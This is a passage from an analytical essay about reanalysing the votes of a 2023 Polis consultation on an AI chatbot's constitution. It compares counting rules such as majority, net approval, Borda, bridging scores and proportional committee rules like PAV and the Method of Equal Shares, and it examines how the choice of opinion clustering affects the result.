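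This works because a voter who approves a selected statement cannot belong to a neglected group, whatever else they approve. The JR check sets these voters aside and counts how many of the remaining voters approve each unselected statement. The selection fails if any count reaches n/k.

For a long list, this may give a clear answer despite the missing votes. If Polis had shown statements at random, a participant with 38 votes would have voted on about 10 of the 75 selected statements, and a single agree vote among those 10 would exclude that person. The 75 statements with the highest GAC could fail the unfavorable test only if at least 14 people agreed with none of them. This seems unlikely unless the data include many people who left after a few votes, which anyone with the released matrix can check.

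If the list had eight statements, about 300 participants would have voted on none of them, and JR at that length protects groups of 126 or more. In the unfavorable completion, well over 200 of those 300 could approve the same unselected statement, so the list would fail. It would almost certainly pass in the favorable completion, so the votes alone could not determine whether it satisfies JR.

Imber and colleagues leave open whether similar shortcuts exist for two stronger standards, proportional and extended justified representation, which entitle larger groups to several statements. Even with a complete matrix, their method of checking these standards is impractical for long lists because its running time grows exponentially with the number of selected statements.

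## Rerunning by majority, net approval and Borda

The easiest rules to try on the 2023 data are those that score statements one at a time. Majority voting is the obvious first choice because it gives every vote the same weight, is easy to understand, and may be what the participants expected. The instructions that Huang and colleagues reproduce asked people to vote on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and did not mention opinion groups or a cutoff.

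Majority voting could mean either of two rules here. A majority threshold accepts every statement that more than half of its voters agree with, while a top-k rule accepts the k statements with the highest agree rates. On the 2023 votes, the two rules would produce very different constitutions.

### A majority threshold

Judging from the published summary figures, a majority threshold would keep every statement that the organizers selected. The GAC cutoff of 0.723 already required an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each group, and the actual shares were slightly higher because of the smoothing. Participants without a group cast too few votes to matter much.

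A majority threshold would also add many more statements. The median GAC was 0.70, so at least 138 of the 275 statements had the support of about 70% or more of both groups. The organizers seem to have selected about 112, because Huang and colleagues list 71 statements that they merged into 34 principles, and the other 41 principles seem to come from one statement each. The threshold would therefore add at least 26.

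The true number is probably much higher, because 70% support in both groups is far more than a majority requires. In the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff analyzed, a majority agreed with 84.2% of the statements that participants wrote and with 70.1% of those that organizers wrote in advance. At the same rates, about 230 of the 275 chatbot statements would pass, twice as many as the organizers selected. The estimate is rough because those conversations covered many topics, but it suggests that a bare majority is easy to reach on Polis, where people mostly propose things that others like.

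The low bar matters because the groups were unequal in size. Group A had about 65% of the participants, so a statement could pass with the support of about 77% of group A, even if everyone in group B disagreed. A statement that everyone in group B agreed with would still need the support of about 23% of group A.

A majority threshold can also accept statements that contradict each other. Suppose 55% of voters agreed that the AI should put the collective good above individual preferences, and 52% agreed that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both statements would enter the constitution. If the same people voted on both, at least 7% of them must have agreed with both. The organizers left both of the actual statements out. The released votes could be used to check whether either had an overall majority.

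### The most widely supported statements

A top-k rule avoids the problem of length. For the closest comparison with the original selection, it would take the 112 or so statements with the highest agree rates. The organizers counted ideas until they reached 95, but counting statements is more practical because nobody has to decide again where one idea ends and another begins. The rule should use agree rates instead of numbers of agree votes, since Polis showed some statements to more people than others.

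The resulting list could still differ from the original one. The overall agree rate counts group A nearly twice as heavily as group B, because A has nearly twice as many members. GAC gives the two groups about equal weight. The table shows four invented statements, assuming that 65% of the voters on each are in group A.

| Invented statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Overall agree rate | GAC |
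|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 |
| U | 80% | 85% | 82% | 0.68 |
| V | 97% | 70% | 88% | 0.68 |
| W | 83% | 89% | 85% | 0.74 |

T narrowly beats U on the overall agree rate but clearly loses on GAC. This reversal would not affect the constitution, because neither statement reaches the 0.723 cutoff. But W gets in under GAC and V does not, and an agree-rate cutoff between 85% and 88% would reverse that.

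Only statements with between 82% and 90% overall support could trade places like this. A statement that just reaches the GAC cutoff has the lowest possible overall support, 82%, if everyone in group B and 72.3% of group A agree with it. It has the highest possible support, 90%, if everyone in group A and 72.3% of group B agree. Statements with more than 90% support would therefore be on both lists, and those with less than 82% would be on neither. The range depends on the sizes of the groups, and would be 80% to 92% if everyone the organizers removed had been in group B.

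If the organizers selected about 112 statements, another 26 or so probably had a GAC between the median of 0.70 and the cutoff of 0.723. That is nearly a tenth of all the statements in a fortieth of the range of scores, so a modest change in the formula could replace quite a few of the selected statements.

The replacements would probably not be rules that group B strongly opposed. At least 112 statements had 82% support or more, so every statement in the top 112 had at least that much. Even if everyone in group A agreed with a statement, about half of group B would also have to agree for it to reach 82%, or about a third with the smaller group B. A short list of very popular statements therefore gives group B considerable protection without referring to groups, while a majority threshold gives it almost none.

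### Net approval

Someone who passes on a statement has not opposed it, but the agree rate treats passes and disagree votes alike. Net approval separates them by subtracting the share of disagree votes from the share of agree votes. Since the three shares add up to 1, this is the same as:

Net approval = 2 × agree share + pass share − 1

A pass counts half as much as an agree vote. If nobody passed, net approval and the agree rate would rank the statements in the same order.

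The median polarization index of 0.25 means that on a typical statement, one side led by 75 percentage points. The index does not show which side led, so a reanalysis has to calculate net approval from the votes. Adjusted for passes, the median index is 0.23, about 8% lower, which suggests that roughly 8% of votes on a typical statement were passes. If the majority was in favor, the votes would be about 84% agree, 8% pass and 8% disagree.

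With so few passes, net approval would change the order mainly among statements with similar agree rates. It reverses two statements only if their pass shares differ by more than twice as much as their agree rates. For example, suppose that 100 people vote on each of two invented statements:

| Invented statement | Agree | Pass | Disagree | Agree rate | Net approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 86 | 2 | 12 | 86% | 74 points |
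| G | 83 | 14 | 3 | 83% | 80 points |

F has slightly more supporters, but four times as many people oppose it. Net approval seems the better measure if the main aim is to avoid imposing rules that people object to. It is less suitable if a rule should have positive support, especially with a low threshold. A statement with 30 agree votes, 60 passes and 10 disagree votes has a net approval of 20 points, although most people expressed no opinion. Accepting every statement with net approval above zero would be even more permissive than a majority threshold. In Gelauff's collection, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author had more agree than disagree votes.

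The reason people passed also matters. Accepting a statement because few opposed it would be a mistake if those who passed did not understand it, but would do little harm if they understood it and did not mind either way. Huang and colleagues did not analyze which statements attracted passes, but suggested that others could do so using the released votes.

Unlike GAC, net approval ignores the groups and gives more credit for passes. A reanalyst should also calculate the agree rate to separate these two effects. The difference between GAC and the agree rate comes almost entirely from ignoring the groups, and any further difference between the agree rate and net approval comes from the passes.

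### The Borda count

For each voter, the Borda count gives a statement one point for every statement the voter ranks below it. Polis participants did not rank the statements, but their votes imply a crude ranking, with the statements they agreed with at the top, those they passed on in the middle and those they disagreed with at the bottom. Tied statements usually share the points equally, so each gets half a point for every other statement at the same level.

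Suppose that a participant votes on all m statements, agreeing with a of them, passing on p and disagreeing with d. The points are then:

- for each statement they agree with, p + d + (a − 1)/2
- for each statement they pass on, d + (p − 1)/2
- for each statement they disagree with, (d − 1)/2

Subtracting one line from another shows that an agree vote earns (a + p)/2 points more than a pass, and a pass earns (p + d)/2 points more than a disagree vote.

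If nobody passes, p is 0 and an agree vote earns (a + d)/2 = m/2 points more than a disagree vote, whether the participant agreed with 5 statements or 200. Each extra agree vote therefore raises a statement's total by the same amount, so the Borda count ranks the statements exactly as approval voting does.

Passes make a small difference under Borda. If a participant votes on 100 statements, agreeing with 84, passing on 8 and disagreeing with 8, each agree vote earns 57.5 points, each pass 11.5 and each disagree vote 3.5. On a scale where a disagree vote is worth 0 and an agree vote 1, this person's pass is worth about 0.15, compared with 0 under the agree rate and 0.5 under net approval. If everyone voted like this, F would score 86.3 and G 85.1, so F would win, as it does on the agree rate.

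The value of a pass depends on the participant's other votes. If someone disagreed with 84 statements, passed on 8 and agreed with 8, each pass would be worth 0.85 on the same scale. But most participants in 2023 agreed with most statements. If every participant had voted on every statement, the Borda count would probably have ranked the statements in nearly the same order as the agree rate.

### Borda with incomplete votes

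People voted on an average of only 38 of the 275 statements, which causes serious problems for the Borda count. If m is the number of statements each person voted on, each vote from someone who voted on 80 statements counts twice as much as one from someone who voted on 40. Dividing each person's points by their own m corrects this. The larger problem is that the points a person gives a statement depend on which other statements they saw.

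The Borda count measures only whether a person prefers one statement to another. Someone who agrees with all ten statements they see therefore gives each one 4.5 points, and so does someone who disagrees with all ten.

This could distort the 2023 results if early and late participants saw statements of different quality. They may have, because participants kept adding statements and Polis favors popular ones. Suppose that everyone votes on 40 statements without passing. Early participants agree with 30 of them, while late participants see better statements and agree with 38. An agree vote is then worth 24.5 points from an early participant and 20.5 from a late one, and a disagree vote is worth 4.5 and 0.5. A statement that only late participants saw would need an agree rate 20 percentage points higher to match one that only early participants saw. That handicap is large, since the agree rate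 and GAC can give different results only for statements between 82% and 90%.

The Borda count in effect compares each vote with the person's own average, so it corrects for people who agree with almost everything. This adjustment would be useful if late participants were more inclined to agree with statements in general. A reanalyst could test this by comparing how early and late participants voted on the same statements. But the agree rate avoids the largest distortions and is much easier to explain, so there seems to be little reason to prefer Borda for these data.

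### Why pairwise choices suit Borda better

The Borda count works much better when people choose between two statements at a time, as they did in the 2023 assembly on AI risks. A statement's Borda score is the number of comparisons it would win if every voter compared every pair of statements, so analysts can estimate it directly from a random sample of comparisons, without treating agree votes as a ranking.

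Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, showed that this takes few comparisons. Their method is to repeatedly pick a random participant and two random ideas, ask which idea the participant prefers, and rank the ideas by their number of wins. They tested it on data from a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law, in which 308 people ranked ideas on 41 topics, with 2 to 15 ideas per topic. The rankings provided 72,003 comparisons.

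From the trend in these data, Lee and colleagues estimated that 1,000 people could rank 100 ideas with an error of 5% by making about 19 comparisons each. An error of 5% means the ranking could have resulted from changing at most 5% of the true comparisons involving each idea. For an error of 10%, eight comparisons each would be enough. Extending the same trend to the 275 statements and 1,002 participants of 2023 gives about 52 comparisons each for an error of 5%, or 23 for an error of 10%. The participants cast about 38 votes each, so a usable Borda ranking would have taken a similar amount of effort. However, this is a long extrapolation, because the trend comes from topics with at most 15 ideas.

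The Finnish data also suggest that people's judgments of separate ideas depend on what they have just seen. Participants gave an idea five stars 39% of the time after giving the previous one five stars, but only 16% of the time after giving the previous one one star. Agree and disagree votes might have a similar bias, although the experiment did not test this.

Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, recommend pairwise choices for ideas that people generally agree with but do not consider equally important. The chatbot statements fit this description well. Small and colleagues mention All Our Ideas, a platform that collects such choices. In Anthropic's announcement, Huang and colleagues say that the organizers debated using it until the launch and abandoned a prototype at the last minute.

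Had they used it, the results would have shown which popular principles people cared about most, but not which statements had enough support to include, because some statements rank highest even if most people dislike all of them. Organizers who want to know both could first ask people to agree or disagree with each statement, then ask them to compare the ones that pass.

### Was the original count already majority rule?

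In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing AI alignment with theories of how judges decide cases, Caputo (2026) criticizes the 2023 experiment as a kind of majority rule. Caputo says the constitution consists of the principles that most voters favored and leaves out minority views. In footnotes, Caputo adds that the majority won on several divisive statements and that the constitution excluded group B's values.

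This account of how the organizers counted the votes is mistaken. The cutoff applied to group B as well as group A, so about 28% of group B, or 10% of all participants, could keep a statement out by disagreeing or passing, even if everyone else agreed with it. Under majority voting, keeping a statement out would take half of all participants.

The majority also did not win on the two divisive statements that Caputo mentions, neither of which is in the constitution. One would have the AI prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and the other would have it put the collective good above individual preferences or rights. Caputo's essay cites the Polis report, which shows how the groups voted but not which statements the organizers later selected. GAC rejects statements that only group A or only group B likes, so it left out the distinctive views of both groups.

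Other parts of the criticism are more convincing. The principles would govern the model for everyone who used it, including people who voted against them, and up to 18% of voters may not have agreed with any given statement that was included. Caputo also wants AI constitutions to protect minority rights. The power to block rules is not enough for that, because group B could not secure a protection for itself if more than about 28% of group A did not support it.

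Leaving a question out of the constitution does not make the model neutral on it either, because the model still has to respond when the question comes up. Caputo argues that models tend to reproduce the majority view in their training data. If so, when the two groups block each other's proposals, the outcome may depend on that majority, which did not take part in the vote.

Whether opponents can block a statement also depends on how the clustering algorithm divides them between the two groups. Suppose 10% of participants oppose a statement and everyone else agrees with it. If all the opponents are in group B, they make up 28–29% of that group, and the GAC is just under 0.72, so the statement fails. If they are spread evenly over both groups, the GAC is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes. With an even spread, it would take about 15% of participants to block it. People with disabilities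 or members of a small religion could easily be spread over both groups, in which case the 2023 count worked much like an ordinary vote with a high threshold for them.

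## Rerunning consensus with different opinion groups

In the 2023 count, the way a clustering algorithm divided voters into groups partly determined who could block a statement. Rerunning the count with different groups, but the same votes and GAC formula, can show how much this mattered.

### How Polis forms groups

Small and colleagues describe the standard method:

1. Polis leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, who would otherwise clump together in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call this minimum "somewhat arbitrary".
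2. It codes agree as 1, disagree as -1 and pass as 0, and fills each blank with the average of the votes cast on that statement.
3. It reduces each participant's row to two numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, usually close to people who voted alike.
4. It moves each point away from the center of the map by a factor of √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number the participant voted on.
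5. It sorts the points with an algorithm called k-means, which starts with k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to save computing, and then combines them into larger groups.
6. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). With a = 2 and b = 5, for example, it is 0.6. Higher averages mean better separated groups. A new number of groups has to win four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

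The 2023 matrix is about 86% blank, but the values used to fill the blanks have little direct effect on participants' positions on the map. Each blank is filled with its statement's average, which PCA then subtracts, leaving a zero. Once the map's axes are set, a participant's position depends only on their own votes, about 38 on average. The small overlap between participants' votes is a bigger problem. If Polis had shown statements at random, two typical participants would have voted on only about five of the same ones, so the distance between them on the map is a rough guide to how much they disagree.

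Without step 4, people with few votes would sit near the middle because most of their row is zeros. With 275 statements, the scaling factor is 2.7 for someone with 38 votes and 6.3 for someone with seven. The scaling corrects for the zeros but also magnifies any chance patterns in those seven votes. Small and colleagues reported in 2021 that a bug made Polis treat rejected statements as ones the participant had voted on. With about 850 rejected statements, the bug would have reduced both factors to about 1.1, so the least active people would have stayed near the middle. Whether it affected the 2023 groups depends on when the developers fixed it and which code the organizers used.

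### What an analyst can change

According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, there is no single right way to detect opinion groups. K-means can find only a limited range of patterns, but its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret. An analyst could reasonably change any of the steps:

| Step | Polis default | Possible alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of votes | 7 | 15 or 20 |
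| Blanks | Average vote on the statement | Predictions from similar voters |
| Map | Two dimensions, from PCA | More dimensions, or another kind of map |
| Rescaling | √(C/Cp) | None |
| Clustering | K-means, continuing from earlier results | K-means from many fresh starts, or another algorithm |
| Number of groups | Best silhouette from 2 to 5 | A fixed number, or a test for whether there are groups at all |

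These changes are legitimate if the analyst makes them for reasons unrelated to which statements win. Most take little work. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents Red Dwarf, a Python version of the Polis method in which PCA and k-means are defaults that the analyst can change. The Computational Democracy Project also lists analyses that use UMAP, which draws a different kind of map, and Leiden, which looks for tightly connected communities in a network.

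Some alternatives also control the size of the groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) proposes radial clustering, which cuts the two-dimensional map into slices like a pizza so that every group has the same number of people. The method was meant for forming discussion groups, but equal sizes would also help with GAC. A group with 5% of the 2023 participants would cast about seven votes on a typical statement. If all seven agreed, the group's estimated agreement would be 8/9 = 0.89, and if one disagreed it would be 7/9 = 0.78, so one person would lower the statement's GAC by an eighth. However, equal slices may split a real opinion group in two.

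Polis's defaults don't allow for the possibility that the participants form a single group. Polis only tries two or more groups, and the silhouette is undefined for one group because it compares a point's own group with the nearest other one. K-means will also divide any cloud of points in two, even if there is no gap in it.

Participants in the 2023 vote agreed on most things, so the two groups Polis found may not have been distinct camps. To check, an analyst could generate artificial votes with the same agree rates and blanks but no groups, run them through the same steps, and see whether the real votes have a clearly higher silhouette score. If they don't, there is a good case for using the smoothed agree rate, which is what GAC becomes with only one group.

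### Why the exported groups cannot be rebuilt

Polis regroups the participants repeatedly while people are voting. Each calculation starts from the results of the previous one, including the axes of the map, the group centers and the count of how many times in a row the same number of groups has scored best. Gelauff calls this the "warm path". It saves computation but makes the final groups depend on the order of events as well as on the votes.

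In an invented example, four people are at the corners of a rectangle on the map, 1 unit wide and 2 units high. The natural two groups are the top pair and the bottom pair. Later votes stretch the rectangle to a width of 3 units, so separating left from right would now be better. But k-means starts from the old centers, which are in the middle of the top and bottom edges. Each person is 1.5 units from the center on their own edge and 2.5 units from the other, so nobody changes groups. A fresh start could find the better division from the same votes.

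The exported files contain only the last state of this process, not the earlier states or when Polis calculated them. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exports "in any meaningful way", though bugs in the code may have contributed. The random starting point seems to matter much less. When he tried six starting points in each of 180 conversations, the groups were identical 97.8% of the time.

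Gelauff also measured how much the warm path affects the number of groups. Of the 271 conversations with usable data, he excluded 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, two with suspicious votes and six others. This left 119. For 112 of these, he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, starting afresh but keeping Polis's other rules.

| Number of groups | Share of conversations, as reported by Polis | Share of conversations, as recalculated |
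|---|---|---|
| Two | 75% | 63% |
| Three | 18% | 13% |
| Four | 5% | 13% |
| Five | 3% | 11% |

The number of groups rose in 33 conversations, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 70, so it changed in three in eight. Gelauff claims only that the new numbers differ, not that they are more correct. Even where the number stayed the same, the groups may have had different members. Because the number had to be between two and five, some conversations with two groups might really have had one, and some with five might have had more.

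It is unclear whether the chatbot vote is among the 119 conversations. Gelauff names Anthropic as a Polis user, but he does not list the conversations in his sample and plans to release the dataset only on the paper's final publication. The vote was large enough to qualify, with about three times the median of 332 participants. It produced two groups, the most common result, but recalculating them could well produce three or more.

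The released group labels for the 2023 data show which groups the organizers used, and reanalysts can compute new clusters to test how much those labels mattered. The loading tool documented in *Datasets* can also fetch the groups that the Polis server calculated, if the conversation is still online. This might work for the chatbot vote, because Huang and colleagues link to its Polis report, but that report shows the data before cleaning.

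### Why more groups mean lower scores

GAC multiplies the groups' smoothed agreement rates, which are all below 1, so adding groups lowers the score even if nobody changes their vote. For each number of groups, the table shows the score of a statement with 85% agreement in every group, ignoring the small effect of smoothing, and the agreement needed in every group to reach the 2023 cutoff of 0.723.

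| Number of groups | GAC at 85% agreement in each | Agreement needed in each for 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

Smoothing increases the difference because it pulls estimates based on few votes toward 1/2. If 139 people voted on the statement, the score would be about 0.71 with two equal-sized groups and 0.39 with five.

An analyst who found four groups in the 2023 data and kept the old cutoff would therefore get a much shorter constitution. This would not show that the public agreed on less than the organizers thought. One solution is to take the k-th root of the score, where k is the number of groups, so that a statement with 85% agreement in every group scores 0.85 however many groups there are. Since taking the root does not change the order of the statements, it is simpler to ignore the cutoff and select the same number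 as before, about 112.

Neither solution removes another effect of regrouping, which is that it changes how much each person's vote counts. Suppose that two invented statements, L and M, have the following support, and the algorithm then splits group A into two halves with identical opinions:

| Invented statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | GAC with two groups | GAC after splitting A |
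|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 80% | 95% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760 | 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.608 |
| M | 90% | 84% | 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756 | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.680 |

L narrowly wins with two groups and clearly loses with three, because splitting A into identical halves makes the formula count A's opinion twice. The split adds no information about what people think. In general, splitting a group with agreement a into m identical parts multiplies the score by aᵐ⁻¹.

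The same arithmetic applies to real clusters that are nearly alike. If a new calculation split either of the 2023 groups, A or B, into two similar groups, the statements the original group liked best would rise in the ranking. Before interpreting such a change, an analyst should compare how the new groups voted. If two of them agree on almost everything, much of the change may be due to double counting.

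### The lowest group agreement

Another way to score a statement is by its agree rate in the group that likes it least, known as max-min or maximin agreement. In the example above, L scores 80% and M scores 84% both before and after the split, so M wins either way. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the lowest approval rate among political groups as its standard for "bridging", or winning support across a divide.

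With only two groups, this score usually ranks statements in much the same order as GAC. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reports that the two scores track each other closely in four Polis conversations. They also cannot differ much in the 2023 data, because a statement whose lowest agreement is m must have a GAC between m² and m. If both scores selected the same number of statements, only those whose lowest agreement is between 72.3% and about 85% could be selected by one score but not the other.

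The formulas do treat those borderline statements differently. GAC lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in another, which is why L beats M at first. The lowest agreement depends only on the least favorable group, so raising L's support in group B from 95% to 100% would not help it. This seems right if the aim is to avoid imposing rules on a reluctant group, but it discards a lot of information when every group is broadly in favor.

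Lowest agreement also tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Splitting a group into parts with different opinions can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and small groups will differ by chance even if their members think alike. Suppose that 85% of all participants support a statement, 139 people vote on it and the groups are equal in size. The lowest agreement would on average be about 83% with two groups but about 77% with five. A fixed cutoff therefore becomes harder to reach, especially for statements with few votes, though the score drops much less than GAC does.

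A statement can also rank high with little support if no statement has broad support. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example in which two groups of six people have to choose three of five items. The same two people, one from each group, support three of the items. Each of the other two items is popular in one group but has no support in the other. The lower of the two groups' agree rates is 1/6 for each of the first three items and 0 for the others, so ranking by the lower rate selects those three and leaves ten of the twelve people with nothing they approve of. Ranking by the product of the agree rates, without smoothing, would select the same three items.

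The 2023 selection is unlikely to have this problem, because so many statements had broad support in both groups. The problem could arise in a consultation on a more divisive question, such as whether an AI should put the collective good above individual liberty.

### Groups fixed in advance

Organizers can avoid clustering by defining the groups before anyone votes, for example by age, region or political party. These groups do not depend on the order of the votes, the number of blanks or the settings of an algorithm. They also have names the public can understand, so it is much easier to explain that a rule had 80% support among people over 65 than 80% support in group B.

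The organizers still have to decide which divisions matter, and their choice gives some people more power than others. If they choose regions, a religious minority spread across the country gets no protection. If they combine every division, the groups become too small. With four age bands, two genders, three income bands and four regions, there are 96 combinations, and a typical statement in the 2023 vote would average between one and two votes from each. Treating age, gender, income and region as separate sets of groups avoids this, but each person then belongs to several groups and can lower a statement's score in all of them.

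Demographic groups may also have little to do with opinions about chatbots. If younger and older people voted alike, the lower of their two agree rates would be close to the overall rate, and the rule would work much like majority voting. That would be a useful finding, but nobody can test it on the 2023 votes without a way to link them to the separate demographics file.

### A continuous alternative

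People's opinions often vary by degree, so a boundary between two groups may separate people who hardly differ. X, formerly Twitter, avoids such boundaries in Community Notes, where users write notes that add context to posts. Roughly, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, apply the same model to agreement with statements. It predicts the vote of person p on statement s, with agree as 1 and disagree as -1:

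predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, and i_p is how much more or less this person tends to agree than others do, whatever the statement. f_p is the person's position on the main axis of disagreement, and f_s is the statement's slant along that axis. If f_p and f_s have the same sign, the person is more likely to agree. The remaining term, i_s, is the statement's appeal regardless of side, and this is its score. A computer fits all these numbers at once by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on extreme values.

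A simplified calculation shows how this differs from GAC. Suppose that everyone in group A is at +1 on the axis, everyone in group B is at -1, nobody passes, and μ and i_p are zero. A statement's appeal is then the midpoint between the average votes of the two groups, and its slant is half the difference. The table applies this to four invented statements from the comparison of GAC with majority voting:

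| Invented statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | GAC | Lowest agreement | Appeal (i_s) | Slant (f_s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 95% | 60% | 0.570 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| U | 80% | 85% | 0.680 | 80% | 0.65 | -0.05 |
| V | 97% | 70% | 0.679 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| W | 83% | 89% | 0.739 | 83% | 0.72 | -0.06 |

All three scores put W first and T last, but V overtakes U on appeal. Appeal averages the two sides, so V's 97% in group A fully makes up for its weaker support in group B. Konya and colleagues reduce this effect by also penalizing slant. They measure each statement's distance from an ideal point with a slant of 0 and an appeal of 2, and choose the closest statements. U is then slightly closer (1.351) than V (1.357).

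For the 2023 data, the model would need 2,555 numbers: two for each of the 1,002 participants, two for each of the 275 statements, and μ. The 38,252 votes provide about 15 for each number, which is probably enough for a rough version, though the positions of participants who cast few votes would be uncertain. The model also doesn't handle passes, so an analyst would have to code them as 0 or leave them out. Because the appeal is not a share of voters, the 0.723 cutoff would not apply, and the fairest comparison would again be to select the top 112 or so statements.

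The model corrects for people who agree with almost everything, and it places moderate participants between the two sides instead of forcing them into a group. But it is harder to explain than GAC, and it does not entirely avoid the problem of group size. Which statements count as neutral depends on where the axis has its zero. If the fitting procedure puts zero at the average participant, zero will be closer to the larger side, and the appeal will resemble an ordinary agree rate. The penalty settings affect this, so an analyst should vary them.

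### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used both scores between April and July 2024, in a project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. They adapted a method first developed for OpenAI's program on democratic input to AI. The project began with separate dialogues within each group and ended with a joint dialogue among about 120 people.

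They set three groups in advance: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Using only two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, would have risked marginalizing Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. The number of groups was therefore a political judgment, which participants could see and dispute more easily than a number chosen by silhouette score.

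In each dialogue, participants wrote statements and voted on some of those written by others, and an algorithm predicted the missing votes. Konya and colleagues then selected a statement if it had high enough agreement in every demographic group or was close enough to the ideal point in the Community Notes model. They did not rely on group agreement alone because there were many groups, based on age, gender, religiosity and so on, and a single low prediction, which might be wrong, could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide.

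Accepting statements on either score is permissive, but the selection was not final. A language model condensed the selected statements into a shorter list, which people from both sides reviewed. Participants then voted on every statement on the list, so no votes had to be predicted. Five demands to world leaders had 90–94% agreement in the group that agreed least, and five messages to residents of the region had 84–96%.

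Participants also ranked the statements, and Konya and colleagues gave each group equal weight in the combined ranking. Of the five messages to residents, the one about both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest minimum agreement (96%) but ranked fourth. A demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements ranked second, though its minimum agreement was the lowest (84%). So even a good measure of common ground may be a poor guide to what people consider most important.

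In the final vote, the finished statements had wide support on every side, at least among people who had chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues did not compare these scores with other rules, so the vote can't establish whether the scores selected better statements than a simple majority would have. They describe the project as a case study and acknowledge that they had little opportunity for controlled experiments.

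The final vote may be the most useful part for organizers of AI consultations. In 2023, participants voted on the original statements, but not on the principles that the organizers produced by merging and rewording them. A second vote would have shown which principles lost support in that process, and it would have made the choice of the first score matter less.

Konya and colleagues also warn that scores of this kind may favor bland statements, since people agree more easily on an abstraction than on a specific commitment. "AI should be respectful" may be an example from the chatbot vote. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested a similar idea on four Polis conversations about ride-hailing and climate policy. It measured a statement's ambiguity by how much raters simulated by a language model disagreed about which actions it would permit. More ambiguous statements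 were no better at winning support from both groups.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the simulated raters were an imperfect substitute for people. In a separate test on university speech policies, their ambiguity scores correlated at only 0.48 with scores based on human raters. A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous, for instance if everyone understands it and it rules out nothing a chatbot would otherwise do. Redrawing the groups would not remove such statements, because people in any group are likely to agree with them.

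## Rerunning with proportional approval rules

Most of the rules so far score each statement regardless of which others are selected, so a group that narrowly loses on one statement can narrowly lose on all of them. Proportional rules choose the list as a whole, giving more influence over the remaining places to people who agree with few of the statements already chosen. They also need no clustering algorithm, because any set of people who agree with the same statements counts as a group.

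### Electing statements like a committee

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that choosing statements by their agree votes is mathematically the same task as electing a committee. Participants are the voters, statements are the candidates, an agree vote is an approval, and the places in the constitution are the seats. Bachmann and colleagues apply the same idea to the 2023 experiment and note that the organizers' procedure had no formal guarantees.

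An approval ballot has only two options, so passes and disagree votes have to be treated alike. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) converts Polis data this way, counting only support as approval. The comparison with a committee is also imperfect because a member of parliament speaks mainly for the people who elected them, while a principle in a constitution affects how the model treats everyone.

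In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) give a simple case against approval voting for committees. If 51% of voters approve one set of k candidates and the other 49% approve a different set, the 51% win every seat. Applied to a list of k statements, justified representation (JR) requires that any group of at least n/k of the n voters who all approve the same statement includes someone who approves a selected one. This prevents the 51% from filling every place on a list of three or more, because the other 49% are then a large enough group to be represented.

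JR is a low bar for a large group, which might deserve several places. Extended justified representation (EJR) raises it. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k:

If at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of those voters must approve at least ℓ of the selected statements.

For example, with 100 voters and ten places on the list, if 35 people all approve the same three statements, at least one of those 35 must approve at least three of the statements chosen.

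### Two proportional rules

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) dates from 1895, when the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed it. If w_i is the number of selected statements that voter i approves, a list's score is:

PAV score = sum over all voters of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/w_i)

PAV picks the list of k statements with the highest score. The first statement on the list that a voter approves adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2 and the tenth only 1/10, so a statement adds more when its supporters approve few others on the list. Aziz and colleagues proved that PAV always satisfies EJR, while approval voting can fail even JR. EJR guarantees representation to only one member of each group, but PAV also ensures that the members of a group entitled to ℓ statements approve, on average, more than ℓ − 1 of the selected statements.

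The Method of Equal Shares (MES) is much newer. Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, introduced it under the name "Rule X". It works like a shared purchase:

1. Each voter gets a budget of k/n, and each statement costs 1.
2. For each statement not yet selected, find the smallest maximum payment ρ that lets its supporters cover the cost. If b_i is what voter i has left, this means that the sum of min(b_i, ρ) over the supporters equals 1.
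3. Select the statement with the lowest ρ and charge its supporters. Each pays ρ, or everything they have left if that is less.
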